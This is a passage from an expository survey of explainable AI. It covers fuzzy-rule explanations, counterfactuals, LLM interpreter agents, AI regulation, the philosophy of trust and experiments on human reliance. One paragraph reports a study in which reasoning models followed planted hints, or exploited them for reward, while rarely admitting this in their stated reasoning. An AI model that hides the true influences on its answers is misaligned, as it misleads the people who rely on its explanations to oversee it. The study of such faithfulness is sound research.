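| Plan the order | the output and two reasons | output first, then the larger reason |
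| Word the sentence | gap short to degree 0.75, closing speed fast to degree 0.6 | "short", "fairly fast" |

The resulting explanation is "The vehicle braked at 57% because the gap was short and it was closing fairly fast." The program has merged two statements into one sentence (aggregation) and used "it" instead of repeating "the vehicle" (referring expression generation).

The sentence leaves out the fact that a short gap makes a collision more likely, because any driver can infer this. Horacek distinguishes such omissions from selection, which leaves out information the user doesn't need. The user does need the information omitted here, but she can supply it herself. He considers single omissions of this kind well understood, but notes that researchers still don't know how to combine several well in context.

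Wording can also exaggerate small differences in the controller's behaviour. At a gap of 20 metres, the braking is 52% at a closing speed of 4.9 m/s and 53% at 5.1 m/s. But "slow" has the higher membership degree at 4.9 m/s and "fast" at 5.1 m/s, so a program that always uses the better-fitting word would describe two nearly identical events in opposite terms. Including the measured speed would prevent the misunderstanding, as would using a neutral phrase such as "at moderate speed" near the boundary.

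### Energy reports for households

Alonso and Mencar describe an application of their framework in NatConsumers, a European project that sent households customised advice on saving energy. The knowledge source was each household's consumption data. The user model classified people by their attitudes and physical circumstances, and each household had its own record of earlier messages. The advice covered general, specific and standby consumption.

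A hierarchy of small fuzzy systems interpreted the data. At the bottom, fuzzy sets turned measurements into words such as "high". Rules higher up combined these words into statements. For example, if average consumption in a group of households is high and this household's hourly consumption is high, then the household's consumption is similar to that of the others. The program then calculated how relevant each statement was, kept the most relevant and inserted them into sentence templates. The final report combined text with graphs.

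If the report tells a householder only that her consumption is similar to that of comparable homes, she may conclude that she has nothing to improve. But under the rule's conditions, both she and the others use a lot, which is probably what she most needs to know.

The reports also differ in subject from the explanations a driver needs. They describe the household's consumption but do not explain why a householder received one piece of advice rather than another. Alonso and Mencar present the reports as an illustration of the framework and include no test of whether households understood them or saved energy.

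Alonso and Trivino, in *An Essay on Self-explanatory Computational Intelligence*, attempt the harder task of having a system describe its own processing. They group the steps under everyday verbs. For a supermarket camera, detecting a customer is "sensing", turning to follow her is "doing", and building a map of her positions is "saying". A lay user can follow such a description more easily than a technical log. But the scheme also includes "feeling" and "wanting", and a customer who read that a camera wanted something could misunderstand what the camera is.

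### What would have led to less braking

A factual explanation gives the reasons for the actual output. A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to differ for the output to differ, so it suits a user who has a foil in mind. Suppose the driver expected braking below 40%. At a gap of 20 metres, the controller's formula reduces to

brake = 30 + 4.5v

and this is less than 40 when v is below about 2.2. An interface could therefore add: "At this distance, a closing speed below about 2.2 metres per second would have kept the braking under 40%."

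This is only one of many true counterfactuals for the same event:

| What changes | Condition for braking below 40% |
|---|---|
| Closing speed only | below about 2.2 m/s instead of 6 |
| Gap only | above about 33 metres instead of 20 |
| Both | for example, 27 metres and 4 m/s |

Programs usually look for the smallest change, but size can be measured in several ways. The gap ranges from 10 to 50 metres and the speed from 0 to 10 m/s. As a share of these ranges, the change in the gap alone is 33%, the change in speed alone is 38%, and the combined change is 17.5% for the gap and 20% for the speed. If the program adds up the changes, it picks the gap alone. If it measures the straight-line distance between the two situations, it picks the combined change. A driver who wants to avoid hard braking in future may find the gap most useful, since she can decide how far behind to follow.

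To give a counterfactual, the program has to run the controller with the changed values or solve its formula. Taking the answer from a single rule can give the wrong figure. One rule gives 40% braking for a short gap that is closing slowly, so an interface might tell the driver that the braking would have been 40% if she had been closing slowly. This is wrong for much of the range that counts as slow. At 4 m/s, "slow" fits better than "fast", but the controller still brakes at 48% because it averages all four rules.

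Fuzzy classifiers are easier in this respect if the strongest rule decides the class. Suppose a bank grants a loan if income is high and time at the present address is long, and refuses it if income is high and time at the address is short. An applicant has a high income to degree 0.7 and has lived at her address for a year and a half, which is long to degree 0.3 and short to degree 0.7. If "and" is computed as the minimum, the rule for refusal has strength 0.7 and the rule for approval 0.3. The factual explanation is that she has not lived there long enough. Because the two rules differ only in the condition on time at the address, the counterfactual explanation is that she would have got the loan if she had lived there for a long time. If "long" rises evenly from 0 to 1 over five years and "short" falls to match, the result changes at two and a half years, and the interface can show this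 figure.

In *How to Build Self-Explaining Fuzzy Systems*, Stepin, Suffian and colleagues (2024) justify the output of fuzzy rule-based classifiers with factual and counterfactual explanations adapted to the user's preferences. They warn that explainability suffers when the linguistic terms are not properly grounded in meaning. An explanation that repeated such a term correctly would still mislead the user.

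### Glass-Box and its users

Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, describe Glass-Box, a voice-controlled device that explains loan decisions in conversation. The decisions come from a decision tree trained on German credit data. A user plays one of ten invented applicants and can ask four kinds of question:

- "Why?" gives the shortest counterfactual, and asking again gives the next one until none are left.
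- "Why despite …?" gives a counterfactual that does not involve the feature the user names.
- "Why given …?" gives one that does involve it.
- "What if …?" gives the decision for a change that the user chooses.

The program finds counterfactuals by comparing the end points, or leaves, of the tree. Suppose the bank approves people who earn up to 40,000 euros only if their savings exceed 5,000, and people who earn more only if they have lived at their address for over a year. An applicant with an income of 30,000, savings of 2,000 and three years at her address is refused. Raising her savings above 5,000 would move her to the neighbouring leaf, where she would be approved. Raising her income above 40,000 would move her to an approval leaf on the other side of the tree. This is also a single change, because she already meets the address condition.

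Sokol and Flach therefore measure the distance between two leaves by the conditions in which they differ, not by how far apart they are in the tree. They don't count a feature that appears on only one of the two paths. The higher income would not be enough for an applicant who had lived at her address for eight months, so this count would be too low for her. The program also has to check the applicant's own data.

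If the applicant in the example asks "Why?", the program might mention her savings. If she then asks "Why despite my savings?", the answer has to be her income. The user selects the causes herself, so the program doesn't have to guess which ones interest her.

Glass-Box can also check a decision for fairness. The designers mark features such as age as protected, and if the program finds a counterfactual based on one of them, it reports unfair treatment. This would detect a tree that uses age directly, but not one that uses a closely related feature, such as years in the present job.

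Sokol and Flach collected informal feedback from 6 AI experts at a conference and 11 visitors to a research festival. Many were satisfied with the answers and said that the personalised explanations, unlike the default one, gave them the information they wanted. Some found the synthetic voice slow, unnatural and clunky, and switched to reading the answers. The most common worry was that they couldn't argue with the device or convince it that the decision was wrong and that the explanation didn't capture the complexity of the case. Some also disliked its stock reply that it could not help with a query.

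The feedback came only from people who had shown an interest in the device, and no one tested what they understood. Sokol and Flach did notice that users tended to misunderstand the scope of an explanation, applying it to similar cases even though the tree might treat those cases differently. For later research, they recommend "Wizard of Oz" studies, in which a hidden person plays the part of the interface, so that a clumsy voice does not affect people's opinion of the explanations.

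The complaint about arguing points to a gap in the design. Miller's slides include a dialogue protocol that he developed with Madumal and others. After an explanation, the user can accept it, ask a further question or argue against it. The explainer can then accept the argument, explain further or counter it. Of the user's three responses, Glass-Box supports only questions. Even if it supported arguments, they would achieve little unless someone at the bank had the power to change the decision.

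Detailed answers carry a risk for the system's owner. An answer such as "had you been older than 25" tells a rejected loan applicant an exact threshold in the decision tree. With enough questions, someone could reconstruct the tree, copy it or work out how to trick it. Sokol and Flach suggest limiting the number of questions or replacing the figure with a phrase such as "slightly older". Either would make the explanation less useful to an honest applicant, who needs to know how much older she would have to be.

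### Language models as interpreters

Glass-Box needed manual preparation for its data set, and its designers expected to repeat much of this work for each new one. A large language model can discuss a new subject without such preparation. Yin and colleagues use this ability in their Explainable Control Framework, the system that fits fuzzy surrogates to a controller. They assign the conversation to four agents, each a language model with its own instructions:

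- The planner reads the user's request and decides whether it concerns one state, a region of states or the controller's behaviour as a whole.
- The interpreter receives the surrogate's rules and salience values, along with any background knowledge the user supplies, and writes a report.
- The counselor answers follow-up questions, with instructions to rely only on the report.
- The monitor reads the log of the process and points out problems such as too few training samples.

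Yin and colleagues tested the planner on 1,000 automatically generated requests, using five small language models that can run on modest hardware. Overall accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 100%. The models always recognised requests about a single state or the whole controller. All the errors were on requests about regions, where the weakest model was right 84% of the time. Such an error could be hard to notice, because the user would get a well-written report that answered a different question.

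The test does not cover the interpreter, which writes the reports that users read. In the published examples, GPT-5.2 was the interpreter. Most statements in its report on the pendulum controller follow from the rules, such as that the force depends mainly on the speed of the swing. But the report also says that the forces oppose the pendulum's motion. The rules give only the size and sign of the force in each situation, so the model had to add knowledge of how a cart and a pendulum behave. The conclusion is plausible, but a reader cannot tell that it did not come from the analysis of the controller.

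Another report explains the controller's behaviour around a single starting state but concludes that the controller maintains balance "across a wide range of system states", which the local rules do not support.

The Turtlebot provides a clearer test, because its rules are few enough to check by hand. Yin and colleagues give a sample of the kind of summary a language model could write about the robot's sharp turn, in which the robot is "primarily reacting to obstacle direction". The surrogate's rules for this part of the path give these turning strengths, where a low angle means that the object is nearly straight ahead:

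| | Obstacle angle low | Obstacle angle medium | Obstacle angle high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target angle low | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Target angle medium | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Target angle high | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

If all nine rules count equally, moving the obstacle from a high angle to a low one raises the average turning strength by 0.07. Moving the target the same way raises it by 0.11, so by this measure the robot reacts more to the target. Yin and colleagues also write that a lower obstacle angle consistently leads to sharper turning, but this is true only in the middle row of the table. People can therefore add unsupported reasons to an explanation as easily as language models can, especially when the reason fits how they expect a robot to behave near an obstacle.

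A program could catch some of these errors by checking a word such as "consistently" against the nine numbers, or by rejecting a statement about all states if the surrogate covers only a few. A statement about purpose, such as that the robot turned to avoid a collision, would be harder to check because the rules contain no purposes. None of the four agents compares the finished report with the rules. The monitor checks how well the process ran, and the counselor relies on the report, so it would repeat any error in the report if the user asked about it.

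The sentence templates in the household reports avoid this problem, since the program can fill them only with statements that the fuzzy rules have produced. But a template can answer only the questions its designer foresaw. A compromise would be to use a language model to interpret the user's question and templates to produce the reasons and figures in the answer. The planner already uses a language model to interpret questions, and the tests suggest that even small models do this fairly well.

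### What a standard and the law ask for

IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, grades the explanations a system offers its users on a scale from 0 to 5. Level 1 requires documentation that explains how the system behaves, and level 2 requires interactive training material. At level 3, a user can ask why the system has just done something and get a brief answer immediately. At level 4, she can ask what it would do in a situation she describes. At level 5, the system explains its behaviour continuously and adapts the explanations to her needs. The factual sentence about the braking belongs to level 3, and the "What if?" questions in Glass-Box belong to level 4. The levels describe which explanations users can get, so a high level alone does not show that the explanations are accurate.

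Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for an organisation that uses it, such as a bank, to interpret its output. Under Article 86, a person can ask the bank to explain the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision, if it significantly affects her in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right covers listed uses such as credit scoring and hiring, so a refused loan applicant could invoke it but a driver whose vehicle braked too hard could not. According to the *National Law Review*, the amending law known as the Omnibus, in force since July 2026, moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. The Act does not require explanations to take the form of rules, salience values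 or counterfactuals. Eiband and colleagues had observed before the Act existed that legal demands often lack specifics on how to meet them in a way that benefits users.

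## What makes an explanation a ground for trust

A refused loan applicant who receives an explanation has to decide whether it gives her a good reason to trust the bank's system, a good reason to distrust it, or no evidence either way. Philosophers who study trust between people have drawn distinctions that help with this question, and some have applied them to machines.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

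Trust is an attitude that one person has towards another, while trustworthiness is a property of the person trusted. Either can exist without the other, as when a driver trusts a dishonest mechanic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus some extra factor, but disagree about what it is.

Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance by how people react to failure. Someone whose alarm clock breaks is disappointed, but someone whose friend breaks a promise may feel betrayed, because she was counting on the friend's goodwill. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* contrasts this view with that of Katherine Hawley, who denies that motives make the difference. For Hawley, trusting someone means relying on that person to keep a commitment. A third group of philosophers requires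 neither goodwill nor commitment, and counts people as trustworthy if they are willing to do what others rely on them to do, for whatever reason.

A braking controller has neither goodwill nor commitments, so on Baier's or Hawley's account a driver can rely on it but can't strictly trust it. If it fails, she may feel betrayed by the manufacturer. The third view fits machines more easily, but on that view an explanation matters to the driver only if it helps her estimate how likely the controller is to fail.

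### Four conditions for a trustworthy system

In *Two Challenges for CI Trustworthiness and How to Address Them*, from the 2017 workshop on explainable CI, Baum, Köhl and Schmidt argue that reasons matter to the trustworthiness of machines as well as people. They borrow Kant's example of a merchant who never cheats his customers because he worries about his reputation. The customers can rely on him to be honest, but Baum and colleagues do not consider him trustworthy, because he acts from self-interest.

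The second premise is that keeping someone's trust requires being able to explain one's motives. A man who breaks a promise to help a friend move house may keep her trust by explaining that he had to take his father to the hospital. The explanation adds to his trustworthiness only if it is true.

By analogy, they call a CI system fully trustworthy if and only if it meets four conditions:

1. It generally does competently what people entrust it to do.
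2. It does so for permissible reasons.
3. It can explain its actions by the reasons for which it acted.
4. Its explanations are accurate.

The example of the merchant is meant to support the second condition, but some philosophers would judge him differently. Russell Hardin holds that trustworthy people act from their own interest in maintaining a relationship, which would include a merchant who wants to keep his customers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of an employer who treats his female employees well only because he likes to have sexual daydreams about them, and whom they would not call trustworthy if they knew his motive.

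A more practical argument for the second condition does not require machines to have goodwill. The merchant may well cheat once he is sure that nobody will find out. Customers can foresee this if they know his motive, but not from his record of honest sales alone. Similarly, knowing the reasons behind a hiring system's past rankings helps predict how it will treat applicants unlike any it has ranked before.

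The third and fourth conditions are less convincing as parts of trustworthiness. A merchant who was honest out of goodwill but unable to speak would still deserve his customers' trust, though they would find it harder to know this. Schmidt and Steffen (2025) argue instead that a user reasonably trusts an autonomous system only if it is trustworthy and she is in a position to know that it is. In their view, it is trustworthy for her only if it shares her goal and pursues it competently, using the information relevant in the context. An explanation is then one way to find out whether a system is trustworthy, and a test or an audit might be another.

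### What the rejected applicant needs to know

Baum and colleagues' main example is a bank's automated hiring system that ranks a young black woman last. She wants to know whether the decision was fair. A trace of the system's signals would not tell her, so she needs what they call a rationalizing explanation, which gives the system's goal and the information it used. For instance, the explanation could be that the system was sorting applicants by qualification and she lacked the required work experience.

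They judge such explanations on three dimensions:

- **Accuracy:** the explanation names the goals and information that actually led to the action.
- **Permissibility:** the action, explained in this way, violates no moral requirement and no practical requirement set by the system's purpose.
- **Graspability:** the explanation uses only concepts that the person receiving it can grasp.

Suppose the system in fact ranked the woman last because it treats people of colour as less qualified. Three possible explanations then compare as follows:

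| Explanation | Accurate | Permissible | Graspable for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| She lacked work experience | no | yes | yes |
| The system treated her skin colour as a sign of lower qualification | yes | no | yes |
| A trace of every signal | yes | no, but she can't tell | no |

The first explanation would reassure her most, although it is false. Baum and colleagues argue that the second explanation does less damage to the system's trustworthiness, because it does not hide the system's bias. People can also use it to limit the harm, and engineers can use it to repair the fault. It does not make the system trustworthy, since the second condition still fails, but it gives her some reason to believe the system's other explanations.

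An explanation can be useful because it lowers trust. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) points out that an explanation may reveal a problem that the user would otherwise have missed. Many studies assume that explanations increase trust, which the survey calls the "explainability-trust hypothesis".

People may be unable to grasp an explanation even when it is a single short sentence. Baum and colleagues imagine a system that discovers a property of perfect employees, "blagh", for which people have no concept. It may be true that the top applicant has blagh, but nobody could judge whether that was a fair reason to hire him. The intermediate results of hierarchical fuzzy systems and the units of neural networks often pose the same problem.

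### Several explanations for the same behaviour

To show how hard it is to find the accurate explanation, Baum and colleagues use a program that sorts whole numbers. Given 3, 5, 0, it returns 0, 3, 5. Its goal is easy to specify: the output must contain the same numbers as the input, each at least as large as the one before. Yet even this simple program has more than one explanation. The explanation might be that 0 is less than 3 and 3 is less than 5, or it might equally be that 0 is less than 3 and 5 is greater than 3.

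The difference between those two hardly matters, but the goal can be uncertain as well. Suppose an observer has seen the program handle only lists in descending order, such as 5, 3, 0. Its goal could then be to reverse lists rather than sort them. The input 3, 5, 0 would show which, because sorting it gives 0, 3, 5 and reversing it gives 0, 5, 3. However, the observer has to think of both explanations before she knows which input to try.

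No one can write a similar specification for "choose the best applicant", so the bank trains a system on examples and hopes it will form a suitable conception of a good applicant. If everyone it has ranked low was both inexperienced and black, inexperience (a permissible explanation) and race (an impermissible one) fit the record equally well. An auditor could submit invented applications that differ only in the stated race, but the system might still be responding to a postcode or school that is closely correlated with race.

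### Inventing, extracting and matching explanations

Baum and colleagues call this situation explanatory underdetermination, and they try to make use of it. They write an explanation as E = ⟨G, Λ⟩, where G is the set of goals and Λ the information used to pursue them. Their proposed mechanism has three parts:

1. The Confabulator receives only the system's inputs and outputs and invents candidate explanations in concepts that people can grasp. Human experts or another program could do this job. If a candidate is accurate, that is luck.
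2. The Extractor records what happened inside the system, for example as a trace of signals. This "Actual Explanation" is accurate, but probably nobody can grasp it.
3. The Matchmaker compares the candidates with the Actual Explanation and puts out the "Best Explanation".

The Matchmaker follows two principles. The Best Explanation must be permissible if and only if the Actual Explanation is, and it must explain every output that the Actual Explanation can explain, given the same input. Because many explanations fit the same behaviour, Baum and colleagues hope that at least one will meet both principles and be understandable. A regulator could also use the mechanism to investigate a particular suspicion, such as racial bias, by having the Confabulator produce explanations that involve it and seeing whether the Matchmaker finds that one of them fits.

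The paper describes what each part should do but not how to build it. The Confabulator is probably the easiest part today, since a language model can write any number of plausible explanations. The Extractor must at least log a network's signals, which engineers can already do. Most of the difficulty is therefore in the Matchmaker.

To apply the first principle, the Matchmaker must determine whether the system's actual reasons are permissible, using a trace that nobody can read. If it could do this reliably, the bank could use it to detect bias without invented explanations. If the Matchmaker is itself a neural network, its users have the same grounds for wanting to know its reasons, and a second Matchmaker would only postpone the problem. Baum and colleagues ask in a footnote how anyone can be certain that the components are trustworthy, and leave the question open.

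One answer would be to test the Matchmaker on systems whose reasons are already known. Engineers could train hiring systems to discriminate in various ways and count how often the Matchmaker found the planted reason. A high score would be good evidence. But people would then trust the Matchmaker for its track record rather than its reasons, and the four conditions were supposed to improve on that kind of trust.

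### Whether equal predictions are enough

The second principle is meant to ensure accuracy, "or something close enough", as Baum and colleagues put it. But it concerns only outputs, and two systems can produce the same outputs in different ways. For example, the two versions of the braking network brake identically, but a statement about what one unit contributes can be true of the first version and false of the second.

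A driver has little reason to care about such a difference, but a job applicant may. Suppose the hiring system marks down everyone from a certain school. One explanation is that the school's graduates have done badly in the job, and another is that most of its pupils are black. Both predict the same ranking for every possible application, so the second principle cannot distinguish between them, although one may be permissible and the other is not. If the trace contains only a negative weight for that school, it may not distinguish between them either. An investigator would have to find out from the training data how the weight arose.

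The principle is also very hard to satisfy for a large system, because an explanation simple enough to understand will rarely fit every output. Rudin objected to surrogates for this reason.

### Whether a controller has reasons at all

If the trace contains only a weight, one may doubt that the system had a reason for marking down the school. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) answer this doubt most fully in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. They distinguish normative reasons, which are facts that count for or against an action, from motivating reasons, which are the considerations an agent relies on, true or not. For example, someone may eat spinach because she believes it is a good source of iron. That is her motivating reason even though, according to the article, the belief is false.

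They then define motivating reasons by function. A piece of information is a system's reason if it plays the right role in determining the output, even if the system isn't aware of anything. By this standard, the braking controller's reasons are that the gap is short and the closing speed is high. Its goal is harder to identify, because the four rules don't mention collisions. If an engineer wrote the rules, the goal is hers. If a genetic algorithm chose the brake settings, the nearest thing to a goal is the fitness function, which in the earlier example rewarded imitating a driver rather than safety. The explanation "the vehicle braked to avoid a collision" would therefore be wrong for the evolved controller, at least as an account of what the search selected for.

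Baum, Mantel and colleagues admit three obstacles for more complex systems. The system may contain nothing that counts as a decision process, people may be unable to access the process, or they may access it but not understand it. As a fallback, they suggest approximating the process with a simpler system to which people can properly attribute reasons, much as LIME approximates a model near one input. Where no process exists, they think interpreting the system's behaviour from outside can produce good enough explanations.

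This fallback is reasonable for many purposes, but it weakens the original 2017 argument, in which an honest explanation differed from an invented excuse by naming what had actually led to the decision. If nothing inside the system corresponds to a reason, an explanation can match only the system's behaviour, and the applicant again has several explanations that fit equally well.

Graff, in *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, rejects the idea that current explanation methods reveal a model's reasons, and names Baum and colleagues among those who defend that idea. Schmidt, Baum and colleagues, in *The Reasons of AI Systems*, defend explaining outputs by a system's practical reasons, starting from the premise that people use AI systems because they work so well. Success is some evidence that a system responds to relevant facts, but weaker evidence about which facts, since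 an applicant's school may predict job performance as well as their skill does.

Designers can avoid part of the problem by building reasons into the system. *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024) describes a reinforcement learning agent with an explicit theory of reasons. A program uses this theory to generate a "shield" that restricts the agent to morally permissible actions. A moral judge teaches the agent through feedback on individual cases. In an example from a follow-up paper, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), the agent has one reason to rescue a drowning person and another to avoid pushing people off a bridge. If it ranks these wrongly, the judge can correct the ranking directly.

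The shield needs no Matchmaker, because it rules out actions for the reasons in the theory. Those reasons do not fully explain which of the remaining actions the agent chooses, since that depends on what it has learned. The theory can be no sounder than the judge's feedback it was learned from.

### Systems that state their reasons in words

Many language models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which seems to satisfy the third condition. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic examined the fourth in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If a model switched to the suggested answer when given the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and an accurate account would mention this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the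 hint in 25% of such cases on average and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In other experiments, models learned to earn rewards by following hints to wrong answers. They did so almost every time, but in most of these experiments they mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for newer ones. The test also detects only the omission of an influence that the researchers had planted, and the rest of the stated reasoning may have been sound. Still, it is a good template for checking stated reasons, because the researchers knew part of the true explanation in advance. A bank could test its hiring system similarly by adding an irrelevant detail to an application and, whenever the ranking changed, checking whether the stated reasons mentioned it.

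### Tested reliability instead of reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that, in medicine, a good test record can justify using a system even if nobody knows how it reaches its outputs. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for almost a century without knowing how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Plausible theories have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred to treat breast cancer by removing the whole breast and surrounding tissue because they believed this made the cancer less likely to return, until trials showed otherwise.

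London therefore wants hospitals to compare opaque systems with standard care in trials, use them only for tasks on which they have proved accurate, and keep checking them. He considers a general preference for simpler, less accurate systems a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends the simpler systems against this charge.

A well-known case shows the strengths and limits of both positions. A neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk for patients with asthma than for others. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. But a doctor who used the network to decide who could go home might have killed some of them. London concludes that people must use a system only for the purpose they tested it for. This is good advice, but someone first has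 to notice that the two purposes differ, which is much easier if they know that asthma lowers the predicted risk.

Other defenders of reliability also take expert knowledge into account. *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* (Buijsman, 2026) attributes this view to Durán and Jongsma. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail their standard even if it tested well, because experts know that face shape is not a reliable sign of criminality. Their standard is more cautious than relying on test results alone, but applying it requires knowing what information the system uses, which is half of a rationalizing explanation.

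Tests are also more informative in some fields than in others. A hospital can find out whether a patient had the disease, but a bank sees only how the people it hires perform, not how the rejected applicants would have done. Baum, Mantel and colleagues discuss a human resources manager who favours an applicant the system has excluded. He could compare his record with the system's and follow the better one, but the records may be equally good or hard to establish. Without the system's reasons, he cannot tell whether its decision reflects something he missed or a bias against her, so his own decision would be arbitrary.

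The comparison with lithium has limits too. A doctor who prescribes it cannot explain the mechanism, but she can tell the patient what illness he has and that the drug helps people with that illness. If an opaque system supplied the diagnosis, she could not give him even the first of these reasons. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, argues that this inability would erode effective and respectful care even if the system were reliable. He would allow doctors to use such systems for patients in desperate situations, or like a spellchecker, for suggestions they can confirm independently. *"Just" accuracy?* adds a fairness argument about decisions that allocate scarce medical resources. A patient who loses out has an interest in how the hospital chose, as well as in how often it chooses correctly.

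Buijsman challenges London's view on its own terms. If the aim is better outcomes, the accuracy of the final decision matters most, and experiments have found that people do not always decide better with a more accurate system. He proposes that people may use an opaque system for support as long as they can explain the final decision without referring to the system, so not every system must be explainable.

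This would suit the bank, where a manager has time to form her own view of an applicant, but not a braking controller, which acts before anyone can decide. In ordinary traffic, a long record of safe stops is a better reason to rely on the brakes than an explanation of any single stop. The record helps less in situations no one tested, where the driver depends on someone having understood, from the rules or by other means, what the controller would do.

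## What experiments with people show about understanding and reliance

A driver may rely on a braking controller that she has little reason to trust, or switch off one that works well. To find out how explaining a system affects such choices, researchers give explanations to only some participants, then compare how well the groups understand the system and how they use it.

### What the experiments measure

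Stated trust is the easiest outcome to measure, because participants report it in a questionnaire. Researchers measure reliance by what participants do, such as accepting a recommendation or letting a car brake on its own. They test understanding by asking participants to predict the system's output, and error detection by including cases the system gets wrong. Joint performance is the quality of the decisions the person and the system reach together.

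An explanation can improve people's understanding of a system but worsen how they rely on it, or the reverse. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that earlier experiments focused on interpretability, trust and satisfaction, with limited work on decisions. Rosenfeld and Richardson had written that the information a system gives should build trust so that people accept its decisions, but this aim does harm whenever the decision is wrong.

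Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, instead aimed for calibrated trust, which matches what the system can do. They also wanted trust to vary with reliability. A driver who trusts the brakes equally on dry roads and on ice has poorly calibrated trust if they work less well on ice. In a single decision, there are four possible outcomes:

| | System is right | System is wrong |
|---|---|---|
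| User follows it | appropriate reliance | over-reliance |
| User overrides it | under-reliance | appropriate override |

Suppose a bank manager reviews 100 recommendations to grant or refuse a loan, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong. Her over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations she follows, and her under-reliance is the share of right ones she overrides. These invented figures show how explanations might change both:

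| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows right recommendations | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Follows wrong recommendations | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Under-reliance | 25% | 10% |
| Over-reliance | 40% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 78% |

Because the system is usually right, her decisions improve by six points even though she now accepts most of its wrong advice. A study that reported only joint performance would not show the rise in over-reliance. It also isn't enough for her to accept advice as often as the system is right. If she followed 80% of the recommendations at random, she would decide correctly in only 68 cases.

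These rates also count cases in which she would have reached the same decision anyway. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) therefore calculates acceptance only for cases where a person's first decision differed from the recommendation. Suppose the manager's first decisions, made before she saw any advice, matched 50 of the right recommendations and 3 of the wrong ones. Without explanations, she then changed her mind in 10 of the remaining 30 cases where the system was right (33%) and 5 of the remaining 17 where it was wrong (29%), so the advice influenced her almost as much when it was wrong as when it was right.

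### Predicting what a system will do

In 2009, Lim, Dey and Avrahami published an early test of understanding with more than 200 participants. They showed people examples of how a context-aware system (one that responds to its user's situation) had behaved, with automatically generated explanations. Participants who were told why the system had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Those told why it had not acted differently understood it less well but still performed adequately.

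This seems to conflict with Miller's view that people who ask "why?" usually want to know why one thing happened rather than another. But the participants were tested on the system's behaviour in general, and a contrastive answer covers only one alternative. The participants may also have had no particular alternative in mind, unlike a driver who expected gentler braking.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) later tested whether people benefit from seeing inside a model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear formula that used either two features of the apartment or eight. Some participants saw its coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, while others saw only its output. Both formulas gave the same rounded prices for nearly all the apartments, so differences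 in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first two experiments, participants who saw the two-feature formula with its coefficients predicted its output best. Those who saw all eight coefficients did worst, even worse than people who saw none. Eight terms is within the limit of seven plus or minus two that designers of fuzzy rules often use, so meeting that limit does not guarantee that people can predict a system's output.

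Participants who saw the short, clear formula were better at predicting its output, but they followed it no more closely than those who saw the long, hidden one. In the first experiment they said they were slightly more confident in it, by 0.25 points on a five-point scale, but their estimates did not reflect this. On typical apartments, participants would have been more accurate if they had copied the formula.

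The third experiment measured reliance more directly, through the weight of advice:

weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

For example, a person who first guesses $800,000, sees a model price of $1.2 million and settles on $1.1 million gives the advice a weight of 0.75. The average weight did not differ significantly between the short, clear formula and the long, hidden one. Nor did it differ significantly when the researchers attributed the hidden formula's prices to a human expert instead of a model.

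### Noticing a mistake

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues included apartments that the formula clearly mispriced. One had three bathrooms but only one bedroom. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for the lack of bedrooms, so its price was far too high.

In the first two experiments, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its price for an unusual apartment less than people who saw only its output. For another unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who had no model gave better estimates than people who had one, and seeing the coefficients made the estimates even worse.

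People who saw the formula's coefficients may have corrected its price less because the coefficients drew their attention away from the apartment's odd layout. Or they may have started from a number that was too high, because participants had first predicted the formula's price and those who saw the coefficients predicted it well. The fourth experiment left out the prediction step, and people who saw the coefficients still corrected the price less, which makes distraction the more likely reason.

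The fourth experiment also tested a remedy by showing some participants a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. In the third experiment, where participants had estimated every price before they learned of the model, seeing the coefficients also did no measurable harm.

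Despite these results, readable models may still help people find errors. The researchers devised the unusual apartments after seeing from the coefficients that the formula would overvalue extra bathrooms. An engineer can look for such weaknesses before anyone uses the system, without the distraction of estimating one price after another. The participants were also lay people with little at stake, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues warn that other tasks, models and users may give different results.

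### Messages from a braking car

Drivers have far less time to take in an explanation. In *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 university students in a driving simulator that braked automatically for hazards such as debris or a pedestrian. About a second before the car braked, one group heard "Car is braking", another heard "Obstacle ahead", a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead", and a fourth heard nothing.

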